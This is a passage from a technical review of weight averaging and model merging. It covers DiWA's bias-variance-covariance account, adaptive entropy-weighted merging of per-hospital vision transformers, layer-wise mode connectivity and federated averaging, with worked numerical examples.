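- The last part, the locality term, is the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs. Here Δ² is the expected square of the largest distance from any model's weights to the average.

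The first three parts give the error of the prediction ensemble. The variance of a mean of M outputs is the sum of the covariances of all M² pairs, divided by M². Of those pairs, M match a run with itself and contribute the variance, while the other M(M − 1) match two different runs and contribute the covariance.

Suppose the correct output is 10 and the runs give 8 on average, with variance 9 and covariance 3. Then:

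| Runs | Bias² | Variance/M | Covariance part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.45 | 2.85 | 7.3 |

However many runs we add, the total never falls below 7. If all the runs gave identical outputs, the covariance would equal the variance and the total would stay at 13. If their deviations were unrelated, 20 runs would bring it down to 4.45. The weight average also has the locality term, which can be positive or negative and is of unknown size. It apparently helped on OfficeHome, where the weight average beat the ensemble.

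The experiments are consistent with the role of covariance. Ramé and colleagues measured how often two models err on different images, relative to how often they err on the same ones. The more the models' errors differed, the more the averaged model's accuracy exceeded the mean accuracy of its members. This effect grew with the number of models, M, as the factor (M − 1)/M implies. Mixing runs trained with three different objectives also raised accuracy on the art domain, from 67.3% to 68.4%.

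### How the kind of shift matters

A diversity shift raises the variance. Training on photographs forces the runs to agree about photographs, but it does little to fix their outputs for sketches. Ramé and colleagues make this exact for very wide networks, whose outputs over repeated runs behave like a Gaussian process (a random function whose values follow a joint normal distribution). Let K(x, x′) be a measure of how similar the network treats two inputs as being. After training on a single image s, the variance at a new image x is

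K(x, x) − K(x, s)²/K(s, s)

If every image has similarity 1 to itself, an image with similarity 0.9 to s has variance 0.19, and one with similarity 0.1 has variance 0.99. The formula does not use the labels. For a larger training set whose images barely resemble one another, the mean variance grows with the squared distance between the training and test sets. These assumptions greatly simplify a real ResNet-50, and in practice images of the same class usually resemble one another.

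A correlation shift raises the bias. Suppose that 90% of red digits have label 1 in training but only 10% do at test time. A network that has learned the training correlation exactly outputs 0.9 for red digits when the right value is 0.1, so its squared bias is 0.64. An average of 20 such networks has the same squared bias because they have all learned the same correlation.

Diversity shifts can raise the bias too. One part of the bias formula that Ramé and colleagues derive covers test inputs from outside the training region. If every run mistakes sketches of wolves for dogs, averaging cannot correct the error. So averaging helps with unfamiliar inputs only as far as the runs disagree about them.

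An older explanation for why averaging helps is that it finds flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Ramé and colleagues argue against this using results from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains directly for flatness. SAM found regions at least as flat as weight averaging did, but it reached 64.5% accuracy on DomainBed, against 66.9% for SWAD. Using SAM in each of DiWA's 20 runs lowered accuracy on the art domain from 67.3% to 66.7%. SAM also made the models less varied, which fits the variance-based explanation.

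### The failure on Colored MNIST

Diversity shift dominates all five DomainBed collections in the table. Ye and colleagues found that most methods do not do equally well on diversity shift and correlation shift, so good results on these collections do not show that a method can handle correlation shift. Ramé and colleagues therefore also tested DiWA on Colored MNIST, using a small convolutional network instead of ResNet-50. In the hardest case, the networks train on two domains where colour predicts the label and are tested on a third where the relation is reversed.

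| Method | Reversed colours (%) | Mean over the three test domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 10.3 | 51.7 |
| Prediction ensemble of 20 | 9.9 | 51.3 |
| Average of 20 | 10.6 | 50.8 |

There are two classes, so an accuracy of 10% is far worse than guessing. We would expect this if all the runs had learned to rely on colour. Averaging made no real difference to the accuracy.

The paper also compares models chosen using data from the test domain. The best single run then rises to 21.5% on reversed colours. The average of 20 runs scores 10.6% in both comparisons, so the wider gap comes from choosing the single run with test data. IRM and Fishr, two methods designed to ignore cues that vary between domains, reach about 59% when chosen using test-domain data but only about 10% otherwise.

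Bias explains only part of DiWA's shortfall. On the domain where colour predicts the label most strongly, the weight average scored 69.1%, the ensemble 71.0% and the best single run 71.5%. The ensemble has the same bias as the weight average, so the 1.9-point gap between them comes from the locality term.

Every run learns the one misleading cue in Colored MNIST. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that combining models can help when they rely on different misleading cues, because each cue then has less influence. As evidence, it reports that WiSE-FT averages of a pretrained and a fine-tuned model were right on many shifted images that both models got wrong. For example, given a picture of a cow on a beach, one model might give "camel" 0.6 because of the sand, and another might give "boat" 0.6 because of the water, while both give "cow"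 0.4. Averaging the scores leaves camel and boat with 0.3 each and cow with 0.4, so the combined prediction is cow.

### Experts trained on different domains

The four-part formula assumes that the runs are identically distributed, meaning that each run's data and settings come from the same distribution. DiWA meets this assumption because every run trains on the pooled data from all the source domains. Experts that each train on a single domain do not meet it, although later work uses DiWA as a baseline for such experts.

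*DICE* (2021) gives a more general formula for prediction ensembles that drops the assumption. It uses the mean of the members' biases in place of the common bias, the mean variance over members, and the mean covariance over pairs of members.

The experts' biases can now cancel. Suppose the correct output is 10, and one expert gives 7 on average and the other 13. Their biases are −3 and 3, so each has a squared bias of 9, but the mean bias is zero.

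Bias can also spread from one expert to the whole ensemble. If the input is a photograph, the photograph expert might have no bias while the sketch expert has a bias of 6. The mean bias is then 3, and its square is 9. This is lower than the mean of the two experts' squared biases, which is 18, but much worse than using the photograph expert alone. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) calls the difference between 18 and 9 the disparity. It is never negative for squared error, so an ensemble is always at least as good as its members are on average. However, this does not guarantee that the ensemble will match each expert on that expert's own domain.

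The uniform average still differs from the ensemble by a term of order Δ², since the proof holds for any set of weights. But the distance changes, because repeated runs of one procedure scatter randomly around a common centre, while each expert's runs scatter around a different centre. Suppose random scatter alone would put each of two models at a mean squared distance of 1 from their average. If the experts' centres are 4 apart, each centre is 2 from the midpoint, and the mean squared distance rises to 1 + 2² = 5. Averaging many runs of each expert removes the scatter but not the 4 contributed by the separation between centres. Longer training may increase this contribution, as each expert moves further toward the best weights for its own data.

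A good ensemble is therefore weaker evidence for a good average when the models are experts. The networks (3, 1) and (1, 3) from earlier are an extreme case. If the right output is 3x, their ensemble is perfect, but their average computes 4x, and all of its error comes from the locality term.

### A bound for models from different distributions

In *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the merged model's excess error that allows each model its own data distribution. The excess error is the merged model's mean loss on new data from the N tasks that the experts trained on, minus the lowest loss that any single set of weights could reach on the combined training data. Because the bound covers only those N tasks, it does not apply to an unseen domain.

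They make five main assumptions:

1. The gradient of the loss changes smoothly, at a rate of at most L.
2. The random noise in each task's gradient is bounded, with variance at most σᵢ² divided by the batch size bᵢ.
3. At every point in weight space, the expected squared distance between the gradient for task i and the mean gradient over all tasks is at most ζᵢ². This is the measure of how much the tasks differ.
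4. The merging coefficients λᵢ are not negative and add up to 1.
5. The merged model's training loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most C times its squared gradient.

The fifth assumption rules out one way that averaging can fail. At the top of a loss barrier, the gradient can be zero while the loss is high, which would violate the assumption for any value of C.

Their proof asks how far the merged weights would move if one training example changed. With η for the learning rate, Kᵢ for the number of training steps and nᵢ for the number of training examples, the result is

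excess error ≤ 8(L + 1)η² Σ λᵢKᵢ(σᵢ² + 3bᵢζᵢ²)/nᵢ + (2C + 1)[χ² Σ λᵢζᵢ² + (χ² + 1)ε]

The first part reflects sensitivity to individual examples. Doubling the learning rate quadruples this part, doubling the training length doubles it, and doubling the data halves it. In the second part, χ² is zero when all the coefficients are equal, and ε bounds the squared gradient at the merged model.

Li and colleagues conclude that there is a best training length, because more steps raise the first part and lower ε. But ε need not fall as training continues, because its term for the differences between tasks grows with training length. When all the experts train for K steps, this term is proportional to NL²ζ²(K − 1), where ζ is the largest of the ζᵢ.

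The two parts also require learning rates that are hard to reconcile. The formula for ε sets the learning rate η to √(N/K), while the first part needs η to be at most 1/(8KL). With N = 8 tasks and K = 4,000 steps, √(N/K) is about 0.045, so both conditions hold only if L is below about 0.0007. The bound is more useful for identifying factors that might matter than for predicting results. Because it is an upper bound, it also cannot prove that a merge will fail.

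The researchers tested its trends on 20 image tasks, including traffic signs, satellite pictures and handwritten letters. They fine-tuned three sizes of ResNet, varied one setting at a time, and averaged the results over 15 random groups of tasks. They ran similar tests on CLIP with 8 tasks, and some of these tests used merging methods that discard part of each task vector.

Higher learning rates sharply reduced the merged models' accuracy, and at a rate of 0.01 the accuracy of every merged ResNet-18 collapsed. Larger batches improved accuracy, as did using all the training data instead of half. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of merged tasks rose from 6 to 12. These trends agree with the researchers' reading of the bound but do not test its numerical size.

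The evidence on training length is weaker. Between 1,000 and 4,000 steps, longer fine-tuning helped some merged networks and hurt others. Li and colleagues count this as support for their account, but almost any result would have fitted it, because it allows accuracy to rise, to fall, or to rise and then fall.

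## Averaging one model per hospital or image style

In DiWA, every run trained on a mixture of all the source domains. Privacy rules often stop hospitals from building such a mixture, but each can still fine-tune its own copy of a pretrained network and share the weights. In *The Mean is the Mirage*, Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026) asked how a new hospital with no labelled images could best merge these networks. They argue that plain averaging is prone to fail here and propose a merge that changes with each batch of test images.

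They used 12-block vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and pass them through the blocks in turn. In the names ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, the last number is the patch width in pixels. All the encoders started from the same pretrained weights, while the classification heads started from random weights. For each domain, the researchers used DiWA's code to train several candidates with different hyperparameters, and kept the one that did best on held-out images from that domain. They then left out one domain at a time, merged the experts for the remaining domains and tested the merged model on the omitted one. On PACS, for instance, they merged the photograph, cartoon and sketch experts and tested the result on art.

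### Three explanations for failure

Ambekar and colleagues first note that the experts' weights drift further apart in deeper layers. They write all the weights of a layer as one long vector, then measure the angle between two experts' vectors and the ratio of their lengths. Among the PACS experts, the angles were small in the early blocks, larger in the later ones and largest in the head. When the lengths differ a lot, the longer vector dominates the average. Averaging in equal proportions might therefore suit some layers and harm others. The researchers also say that training on different domains removes the straight low-loss path between experts, but they illustrate this with a sketch of a loss barrier and do not measure the loss along the path.

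Ambekar and colleagues' next explanation is that heads no longer match encoders. The encoders share a pretrained start, so their early layers stay fairly compatible. Each head learns from scratch and adapts to the mix of classes and the decision boundaries in its own domain. Some pairs of heads ended up more than 80 degrees apart. They conclude that the encoder and the head need separate merging proportions.

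Finally, a fixed average cannot adapt to a changing stream of test images. A hospital's scanner, protocol and patients can all change between batches, so proportions that suit one batch may not suit the next. Ambekar and colleagues also argue geometrically that the average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves, so averaging should weaken the class scores.

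### Weighting experts by confidence

Their remedy gives more weight to the experts that are more confident about the current batch. They measure confidence by entropy, which is zero when an expert puts all its probability on one class and grows as the probability spreads out. If p_c is the predicted probability of class c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Let E_k be expert k's mean entropy over the batch. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, expert k's share of the merged encoder is

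α_k = (1/E_k) / Σ_j (1/E_j)

Three experts with entropies of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 get shares of 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%.

The head gets its own shares, in two steps:

1. Choose a reference expert, the one with the highest value of (1 + C_k)/E_k. Here C_k measures how little the expert's predictions change when the images undergo simple alterations.
2. Give each expert a share of the head proportional to exp(−τ|E_k − E_ref|), where E_ref is the reference expert's entropy.

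A larger constant τ gives the reference a larger share. If the expert with entropy 0.2 is the reference, the shares are about 46%, 34% and 20% at τ = 1, and about 81%, 18% and 1% at τ = 5. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, an expert that is more confident than the reference but less stable also loses weight. A moving average then smooths the shares from one batch to the next.

The method needs no labels or further training, but it has to run every expert on each batch, including altered copies of the images, before it can run the merged model. That takes more computation than a prediction ensemble, so the usual reason for averaging weights no longer applies. Ambekar and colleagues report 40 seconds and 3.5 GB of memory for PACS on one A100 GPU. They do not report results for an obvious baseline, an ensemble that weights the experts' outputs by the same entropies.

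### Results on nine datasets

Five of the datasets are medical and four contain ordinary images. The domains are different hospitals only in Messidor, a collection of retinal photographs. The table gives percent accuracy on the unseen domain. "Mean" is the uniform average and "adaptive" is the entropy-weighted merge.

| Dataset | What separates the domains | B/32 ensemble | B/32 mean | B/32 adaptive | B/16 ensemble | B/16 mean | B/16 adaptive |
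|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDog (dividing cells) | Tumour type | 89.24 | 89.65 | 89.70 | 89.22 | 89.07 | 91.00 |
| Organs (CT slices) | Viewing plane | 69.87 | 66.93 | 70.21 | 73.71 | 71.26 | 74.60 |
| Histopantum (tissue) | Cancer type | 92.16 | 89.48 | 93.92 | 89.87 | 89.48 | 91.00 |
| ISIC (skin) | Hair, rulers, bubbles | 86.89 | 85.60 | 87.10 | 86.24 | 85.82 | 86.60 |
| Messidor (retinas) | Hospital | 49.75 | 49.50 | 52.33 | 54.58 | 52.81 | 55.73 |
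| PACS | Image style | 80.46 | 83.91 | 86.15 | 84.00 | 84.72 | 87.60 |
| VLCS | Source collection | 78.51 | 77.54 | 80.33 | 77.21 | 77.67 | 79.80 |
| OfficeHome | Image style | 74.20 | 75.46 | 76.34 | 77.83 | 78.44 | 80.20 |
| TerraIncognita | Camera site | 30.42 | 27.64 | 32.15 | 41.22 | 40.43 | 46.74 |

The adaptive merge had the highest accuracy in all 18 comparisons. Its lead over the mean ranged from 0.05 points on MiDog with ViT-B/32 to 6.3 points on TerraIncognita with ViT-B/16, and averaged 2.6 points.

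The mean did worse than the adaptive merge, but it did not collapse. It trailed the ensemble by about half a point on average and by 2.9 points at worst, on Organs with ViT-B/32. It beat the ensemble in six of the 18 comparisons, by as much as 3.5 points on PACS with ViT-B/32. Ambekar and colleagues use that same dataset and network to explain why the mean fails, which makes it an awkward example, although their analysis covers only the case with art left out and the score averages over all four domains.

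Accuracy on TerraIncognita was low for every method. With ViT-B/32, the mean reached 27.6% and the ensemble only 30.4%, so the experts themselves seem to transfer poorly to a new camera site. That 2.8-point loss from merging is moderate, but we cannot calculate exactly how much accuracy merging loses compared with the individual experts, because Ambekar and colleagues don't report each expert's accuracy on the unseen domain.

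The mean also compared well with more elaborate merging methods. TIES-Merging, which drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts in sign, did worse than the mean in 12 of the 18 comparisons. RegMean++ scored 59.3% on VLCS with ViT-B/32, against 77.5% for the mean. The researchers mostly used default settings for these methods, and tuning might have improved the results.

### Mixed test streams

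A vision transformer's prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch, so a fixed average makes the same predictions if the same images arrive in a different order. A changing stream therefore does not make the average less accurate, but it does give an adaptive method a chance to do better.

Ambekar and colleagues tested this by making batches with very uneven mixes of classes, and also by presenting related images close together in time. In their most extreme test on PACS, 29 of the 32 images in a batch typically came from one class. The adaptive merge again beat the other methods, and its lead was larger when the batches were more uneven. They also tested its two components separately under this extreme skew, using ViT-B/32:

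| Merging proportions | PACS (%) | Organs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy weights only | 85.23 | 69.81 |
| Separate head weights only | 84.27 | 67.80 |
| Both | 87.33 | 70.70 |

With both components, the method was slightly more accurate than on ordinary batches, where it scored 86.15% on PACS and 70.21% on Organs. When most of a batch belongs to one class, it may be easier to find the expert that recognises that class.

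These streams vary the classes and the order of the images, but each test still uses a single unseen domain, so none reproduces a hospital where two scanners feed the same batch. The method uses only one set of proportions per batch, which would have to be a compromise between the scanners. An ensemble could weight the models' predictions differently for each image.

Entropy weighting can also favour a network that is confident but wrong. On Colored MNIST, this could happen with a network that relies on colour when the colours are reversed. Ambekar and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may be unreliable under severe shifts and suggest also checking whether predictions stay consistent.

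### Does a shorter average matter?

The argument about shrinkage is simple to check. By the length formula used in Model Stock, averaging two weight vectors of equal length at an angle θ multiplies their length by cos(θ/2). For K vectors with the same angle between every pair, the factor is

√((1 + (K − 1) cos θ)/K)

This gives the following losses of length:

| Angle between vectors | 2 experts | 3 experts | 6 experts |
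|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 13% | 18% | 24% |
| 80° | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| 90° | 29% | 42% | 59% |

Ambekar and colleagues use the formula for two vectors and mark a loss of 50% or more as critical. Two heads reach that level only when the angle between them is at least 120 degrees. The paper describes head angles above 80 degrees and close to a right angle, which imply a loss of between a quarter and a third for two experts. The loss would be somewhat larger in its PACS example, which has three experts.

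Even a large loss of length can leave every prediction unchanged. If every weight and bias in a linear head shrinks by a third, every class score also shrinks by a third, so the same class still scores highest and only the confidence changes. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 84%. After all three shrink by a third, its probability is about 71%.

Averaging different heads changes their direction as well as shrinking them. Some class scores may shrink more than others, and this can change which class scores highest. The same thing happens in an ensemble, because when heads share an encoder, averaging their weights gives the same raw scores as averaging their raw outputs. The shorter head therefore cannot explain why weight averaging does worse than averaging outputs.

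MiDog provides a rough test. It has seven tumour types, so each merge combines six experts. If their heads were at right angles, the average head would lose 59% of its length, more than in the PACS example. But the mean scored 0.4 points above the ensemble with ViT-B/32 and only 0.15 points below it with ViT-B/16. Ambekar and colleagues do not report the head angles for MiDog, so this result is only suggestive.

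Shrinkage inside the encoder is more complicated because each block of a vision transformer contains normalization layers. These layers subtract the mean of their input and divide by its standard deviation, so halving the whole input leaves the normalized result almost unchanged. They then apply a learned scale and bias. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) proves that, for a given normalized input, the plain mean of the experts' scales and biases comes closest to the average of their outputs.

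Normalization cannot undo every kind of shrinkage. Each block adds its output to a running sum, so if one block's weights shrink more than the others', its share of the sum becomes too small, and rescaling the whole sum cannot correct that. Shrinkage also affects attention, which multiplies queries by keys. Both come from weight matrices, so shrinking those matrices by 10% reduces the attention scores by 19% and spreads attention more evenly.

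Other work suggests that restoring lost size can help. When Crisostomi merged separately trained image classifiers after matching their hidden units, accuracy improved with REPAIR, a correction that resets the statistics of the merged network's activations. *MAGIC* (2025) reports that merged models produce smaller task-specific changes in their features than experts do, and that some layers are more sensitive to this than others. Song and Zheng conclude that methods that preserve size beat plain averaging when the source models point in very different directions, but that the benefit fades for models with good linear connectivity. Encoders that start from the same pretrained weights usually have good linear connectivity.

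### Right angles without any domain shift

Heads with different random initial weights start almost exactly at right angles to each other because they have so many weights. With 768 features and the seven classes of PACS, a ViT-B head has 5,376 weights, and the angle between two random vectors with that many entries is typically within one degree of 90.

Training on the same data would then bring the heads closer together, but perhaps not by much. Suppose each head keeps its random starting weights, which have length 1, and training adds the same change of length 0.46 to both. The angle between the heads is still 80 degrees, even though they have learned exactly the same thing. All the remaining difference comes from their random starts. An angle of 80 degrees is therefore no evidence that differences between hospitals or image styles made the heads diverge.

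The random starts could also explain much of the lost accuracy. When Ramé and colleagues gave their runs different initial heads, the averaged model scored 2.5 points below the ensemble, even though every run trained on the same mixture of domains. That gap is nearly as large as the largest gap in the nine-dataset comparison, although the networks were of a different kind.

The missing control is a set of models that differ in their random heads and hyperparameters but not in their domain. Ambekar and colleagues trained several candidates per domain before choosing one, so they could have measured the angles between candidates from the same domain and tested their average. If the angles and the lost accuracy were about the same as for models from different domains, domain differences would not be the cause. Another test would give every expert the same initial head and let only the domains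 differ. Any drift beyond the ordinary randomness of training would then come from the data.

### Two kinds of angle

Larger angles went with larger gains from averaging in model soups, but Ambekar and colleagues treat them as a warning. The two groups measure different angles, however. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between task vectors, whereas Ambekar and colleagues define theirs on all of a layer's weights, including the pretrained part. They cite Jang and colleagues for the calculation, but Jang's team uses task vectors, like Wortsman's.

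Two experts' task vectors can differ much more in direction than their complete weights do. Suppose a layer's pretrained weights have length 20, and each expert adds a task vector of length 1 at right angles to the pretrained weights and to the other task vector. The experts' complete weights are then only about 4 degrees apart. Averaging makes the task vector 29% shorter than each original, but it shortens the complete weights by less than 0.1%. So a soup can combine very different changes while most of each layer stays the same.

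A randomly initialized head has no pretrained part to keep its complete weights aligned with those of another head. If two such heads are at right angles, they have almost nothing in common, and neither started from good weights. Wortsman's team avoided this by starting every head from the same linear probe or from a classifier built from CLIP's text features.

Models trained on the same data can also have large angles between their task vectors. The distances that Jang and colleagues measured imply that the task vectors of their 50 models, which differed only in random seed, were typically about 60 degrees apart. In a soup of such models, much of the difference is noise, and averaging helps by reducing it. Between models from different hospitals, some of the difference may be knowledge about a particular scanner, which averaging would weaken. The angle is the same in both cases, so we can't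 use it to tell which kind of difference we have.

### Heads that no longer fit the features

A mismatch between encoders and heads can be serious even if averaging doesn't shorten the heads' weight vectors. When we average both the encoders and the heads, the merged network's scores are the mean of the scores all the heads would give on the merged encoder's features. Those features differ from the ones each head was trained on. Ambekar and colleagues' explanation seems strongest on this point.

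Georgakilas, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Tuned Experts*, found a much larger failure of this kind. They fine-tuned DINOv2, an image network pretrained without labels, separately on eight classification tasks. They then averaged the encoders but kept each task's original head, so the heads lost no length from averaging. The merged encoder scored 29.5% on average, compared with 91.4% for the separate experts. However, tasks with different classes are a harder case than domains that share the same classes.

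They then changed the order of training. They first trained each head on the frozen pretrained encoder, and then froze the head and fine-tuned the encoder to suit it. The results on DINOv2 changed dramatically:

| Accuracy (%) | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ordinary experts | 29.53 | 21.17 | 24.24 |
| Average of head-first experts | 87.63 | 87.92 | 87.14 |
| Pretrained encoder with trained heads | 85.33 | 87.18 | 87.20 |

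The experts themselves were about equally good under both procedures. On eight tasks, the head-first experts averaged 93.0%, 1.6 points above the ordinary ones. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning changes the encoder's pretrained features less when the head has already been fitted to them. In CLIP, features from the head-first experts did stay closer to the pretrained ones.

The improvement looks less impressive beside the last row of the table, where training only the heads did almost as well as averaging the head-first experts, and slightly better on 20 tasks. Most of the recovery may therefore come from keeping the encoder close to its starting weights and giving it heads that suit it. Georgakilas and colleagues caution that their comparison changes the heads as well as the encoders, so it cannot show that the encoder changes themselves are more compatible.

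Replacing the heads after merging is another way to avoid the mismatch. de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Task Alignment*, merged encoders for laser-scanner data from four driving datasets that had different sensors and label sets. They then froze the merged encoder and trained a new linear head on it for each dataset. Task arithmetic, which is a plain average up to a choice of scale, kept 97.8% of the experts' performance, so these encoders could be merged despite the differences between sensors. However, the test used new data from the same four sources, and training the new heads required labels that an unseen hospital would not have.

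### How drift changes with depth

The depth pattern in the PACS experts comes from whole weight vectors, so it mixes fine-tuning changes with the shared pretrained weights. Measurements of fine-tuning changes alone give a less regular picture. de Jorge and colleagues measured the length of the task vector in each of 12 transformer layers, for 20 CLIP classifiers and for four models with very different jobs:

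| Fine-tuned model | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, satellite images | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| CLIP, cars | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Depth estimation | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Labelling every pixel | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Camera position | 22.7 | 22.8 | 25.7 |
| 3D human bodies | 47.1 | 57.2 | 69.5 |

Across the 20 classifiers, the mean length rose only slightly, from about 0.67 in the first layer to 0.73 in the last. It rose much more across the layers of the networks for pixel labelling and depth estimation. So later layers do not always move further, even in networks of the same general design.

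The differences between rows are far larger than those between layers. An equal average of the last four models would consist mostly of the change for 3D human bodies because that change is so large. This supports Ambekar and colleagues' concern about unequal lengths. De Jorge and colleagues also found that merging worked best for groups of experts with small task vectors of similar length.

The learning rate affects the overall size of the weight changes more clearly than their distribution across layers. *DisTaC* (2025) compared ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The higher rate lengthened the task vector by nearly the same factor in every block.

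The layers' computations can follow a different pattern from their weights. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over an image. Ordinary fine-tuning on pictures of pets at a high learning rate reduced this spread most in the later layers, with a 20% drop in the last layer. The same tendency was weaker for satellite images, where attention became slightly wider on average at the lowest learning rate.

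Later layers might change more simply because they receive larger updates. Training sends an error signal backward from the output, and the signal can weaken before it reaches the early layers. Billa (2026) tested this explanation on language models in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*. He recorded their hidden states, the vectors of activations that each layer produces, on 290 fixed inputs before and after fine-tuning, then fitted a line to the amount of change at seven depths. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs, meaning that change grew toward the output.

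For the control, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights moved by 0.1% of their length. The direction of each update stayed the same, but later layers could no longer take larger relative steps. If update size were the whole explanation, the slope should have disappeared. These are the results for models that continued training on their original kind of task, predicting missing or upcoming words:

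| Model | Arrangement of each block | Ordinary slope | Slope with equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |

In a sequential block, attention feeds its output into the next part, while in a parallel block both parts read the same input. Across all the training tasks, the slope remained positive in 10 of 12 tests with sequential blocks but was clearly positive in only two of eight with parallel blocks. Model size also matters. With equal steps, the larger Pythia-1.4B had a slope of 0.265, while its smaller relative had no slope.

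Update size therefore explains the depth pattern in some networks but not in others. Standard vision transformers use sequential blocks, so their pattern might also remain after controlling for update size, but Billa did not test image models. He also compared each model with its own pretrained version rather than with other experts, and two experts could both change a great deal in their last layers and still agree with each other.

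Greater change in the later layers doesn't mean that a merge should give them less weight. *LARV* (2026) argues that early layers are more fragile, and gives their task vectors less weight and those of later layers more. *Beyond Uniform Subspaces* (2026) also increases the contribution of later layers. It reports that the changes in these layers concentrate in fewer directions, and that its merging method would otherwise shrink them too much.

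## Averaging layer by layer, and in federated learning

The distance between two layers does not measure how much harm averaging them will do. Averaging one layer and leaving the rest of the network alone is a more direct test. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) ran this test on image classifiers and language models and found that averaging almost any single layer does little harm, even when averaging the whole network ruins it.

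### Averaging one layer at a time

The layer-wise barrier between two trained networks, A and B, is the loss of A with one layer replaced by the mean of A's and B's versions, minus the mean loss of the two original networks. Replacing the layer in B instead gives a second value, which may be different. A cumulative barrier is the same measurement for a group of layers.

The main experiments used pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights on CIFAR-10, without normalization layers. When both networks trained on the full dataset, averaging every layer raised the training loss by 2.3 at the end of training. Giving all ten classes equal probability also produces a loss of about 2.3 (ln 10), so the averaged network was roughly as bad as guessing. Averaging only one layer never raised the loss by more than 0.5, and by the end of training the worst layer raised it by only 0.2. Adilova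 and colleagues also found no layer-wise barriers between networks with different random starts, or between networks trained on separate data with very different mixes of classes.

The loss rose when Adilova and colleagues averaged several layers together. Averaging the first five of the 21 layers, counting from the input, raised it by 0.2, the first seven by 1.4 and the first eleven by 2.1. Averaging the remaining layers too changed little, but the loss was already close to that of guessing, so this test alone cannot show whether averaging the later layers does harm. The researchers also averaged layers starting from the output, and tried averaging only the layers at both ends. All these tests indicated that the middle layers cause the barrier. It arose in the same place whether or not the networks' data differed.

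Some language models were exceptions. In a small GPT-like model that used the same weights for its first and last layers, averaging only the last layer did as much harm as averaging all the layers. Small models from Pythia, a family of open language models, also had a large barrier at the last layer when trained on different datasets, but a larger Pythia model did not.

### Why one layer does little harm

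Part of the explanation comes from deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. If all the layers but one stay fixed, the output is a linear function of the remaining layer. Let E be the network's error with its own layer, and D the change in output from switching to the other network's layer. A fraction α of the way between the two layers, the squared loss is

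L(α) = ‖E + αD‖²

Its second derivative is 2‖D‖², which is never negative, so the loss cannot form a bump between the two ends.

However, one of those ends is a hybrid, A with B's layer in place of its own, and the theorem does not guarantee that the hybrid performs well. For example, the two-weight networks (3, 1) and (1, 3) both compute 3x. Averaging only the second layer of the first network gives (3, 2), which computes 6x, while averaging both layers gives (2, 2), which computes 4x. So even in a linear network, averaging one layer can do more harm than averaging both. Experiments show that large networks usually tolerate averaging one layer, which the theorem makes less surprising but does not prove.

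Adilova and colleagues also asked whether layers tolerate averaging simply because they tolerate any change. Using vision transformers with the same random start but different training settings, they moved each layer either toward the other network or the same distance in a random direction. Random changes did much less harm. Networks are therefore unusually sensitive to changes in the direction of another trained network, which helps explain why distance alone predicts barriers poorly. The early attention and fully connected layers were the most sensitive, and the classification head was not. Networks in flatter regions of the loss also tolerated the change better.

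### Federated averaging

These experiments average finished networks. In federated learning, averaging is instead part of training. Clients, such as phones or hospitals, keep their data and exchange only weights with a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging:

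1. The server sends the current weights to a group of clients.
2. Each client trains the network on its own data for a while.
3. The clients return their weights, and the server averages them, giving more weight to clients with more data.
4. The next round starts from this average.

If each client takes just one gradient step on all its data, and every client takes part, the result is the same as training on the pooled data. Let w be the current weights, η the learning rate, gₖ client k's gradient and pₖ its share of the data. Then

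Σ pₖ(w − ηgₖ) = w − η Σ pₖgₖ

The sum on the right is the gradient for the pooled data, so how the data are divided doesn't matter. At the other extreme, every client finishes training before the server averages the weights once, as in a model soup or the hospital merges.

Taking one step per round is slow because every client must send a full set of weights each round. McMahan and colleagues tested longer local training with 100 clients, most of which had images of only two digits. With longer training, a small convolutional network reached 99% accuracy in 173 rounds, compared with 483 for one step per round. The reduction was much greater, from 626 rounds to 18, when all the clients had the same mix of digits. But with five steps per round, the two-digit clients needed 1,000 rounds, more than with one step.

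### Good models with a poor average

Suppose two clients are fitting a single weight x. The first has loss x²/2 and the second has loss 5(x − 1)², so their best values are 0 and 1, which average to 0.5. The derivative of the summed loss is x + 10(x − 1), which is zero at x = 10/11. The summed loss is 1.375 at the average and 0.455 at this minimum. The minimum is much closer to 1 because the second client's loss curves ten times as sharply.

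This failure can happen without a bump in the loss. The summed loss is 5 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1, with a smooth bowl between them, but the average is worse than the second client's own model.

Averaging more often fixes the problem. Suppose both clients use gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and average their weights after every K steps. In K steps, the first client's distance from its own optimum shrinks by a factor r₁ = 0.99ᴷ, and the second client's by r₂ = 0.9ᴷ. After many rounds, the average settles at

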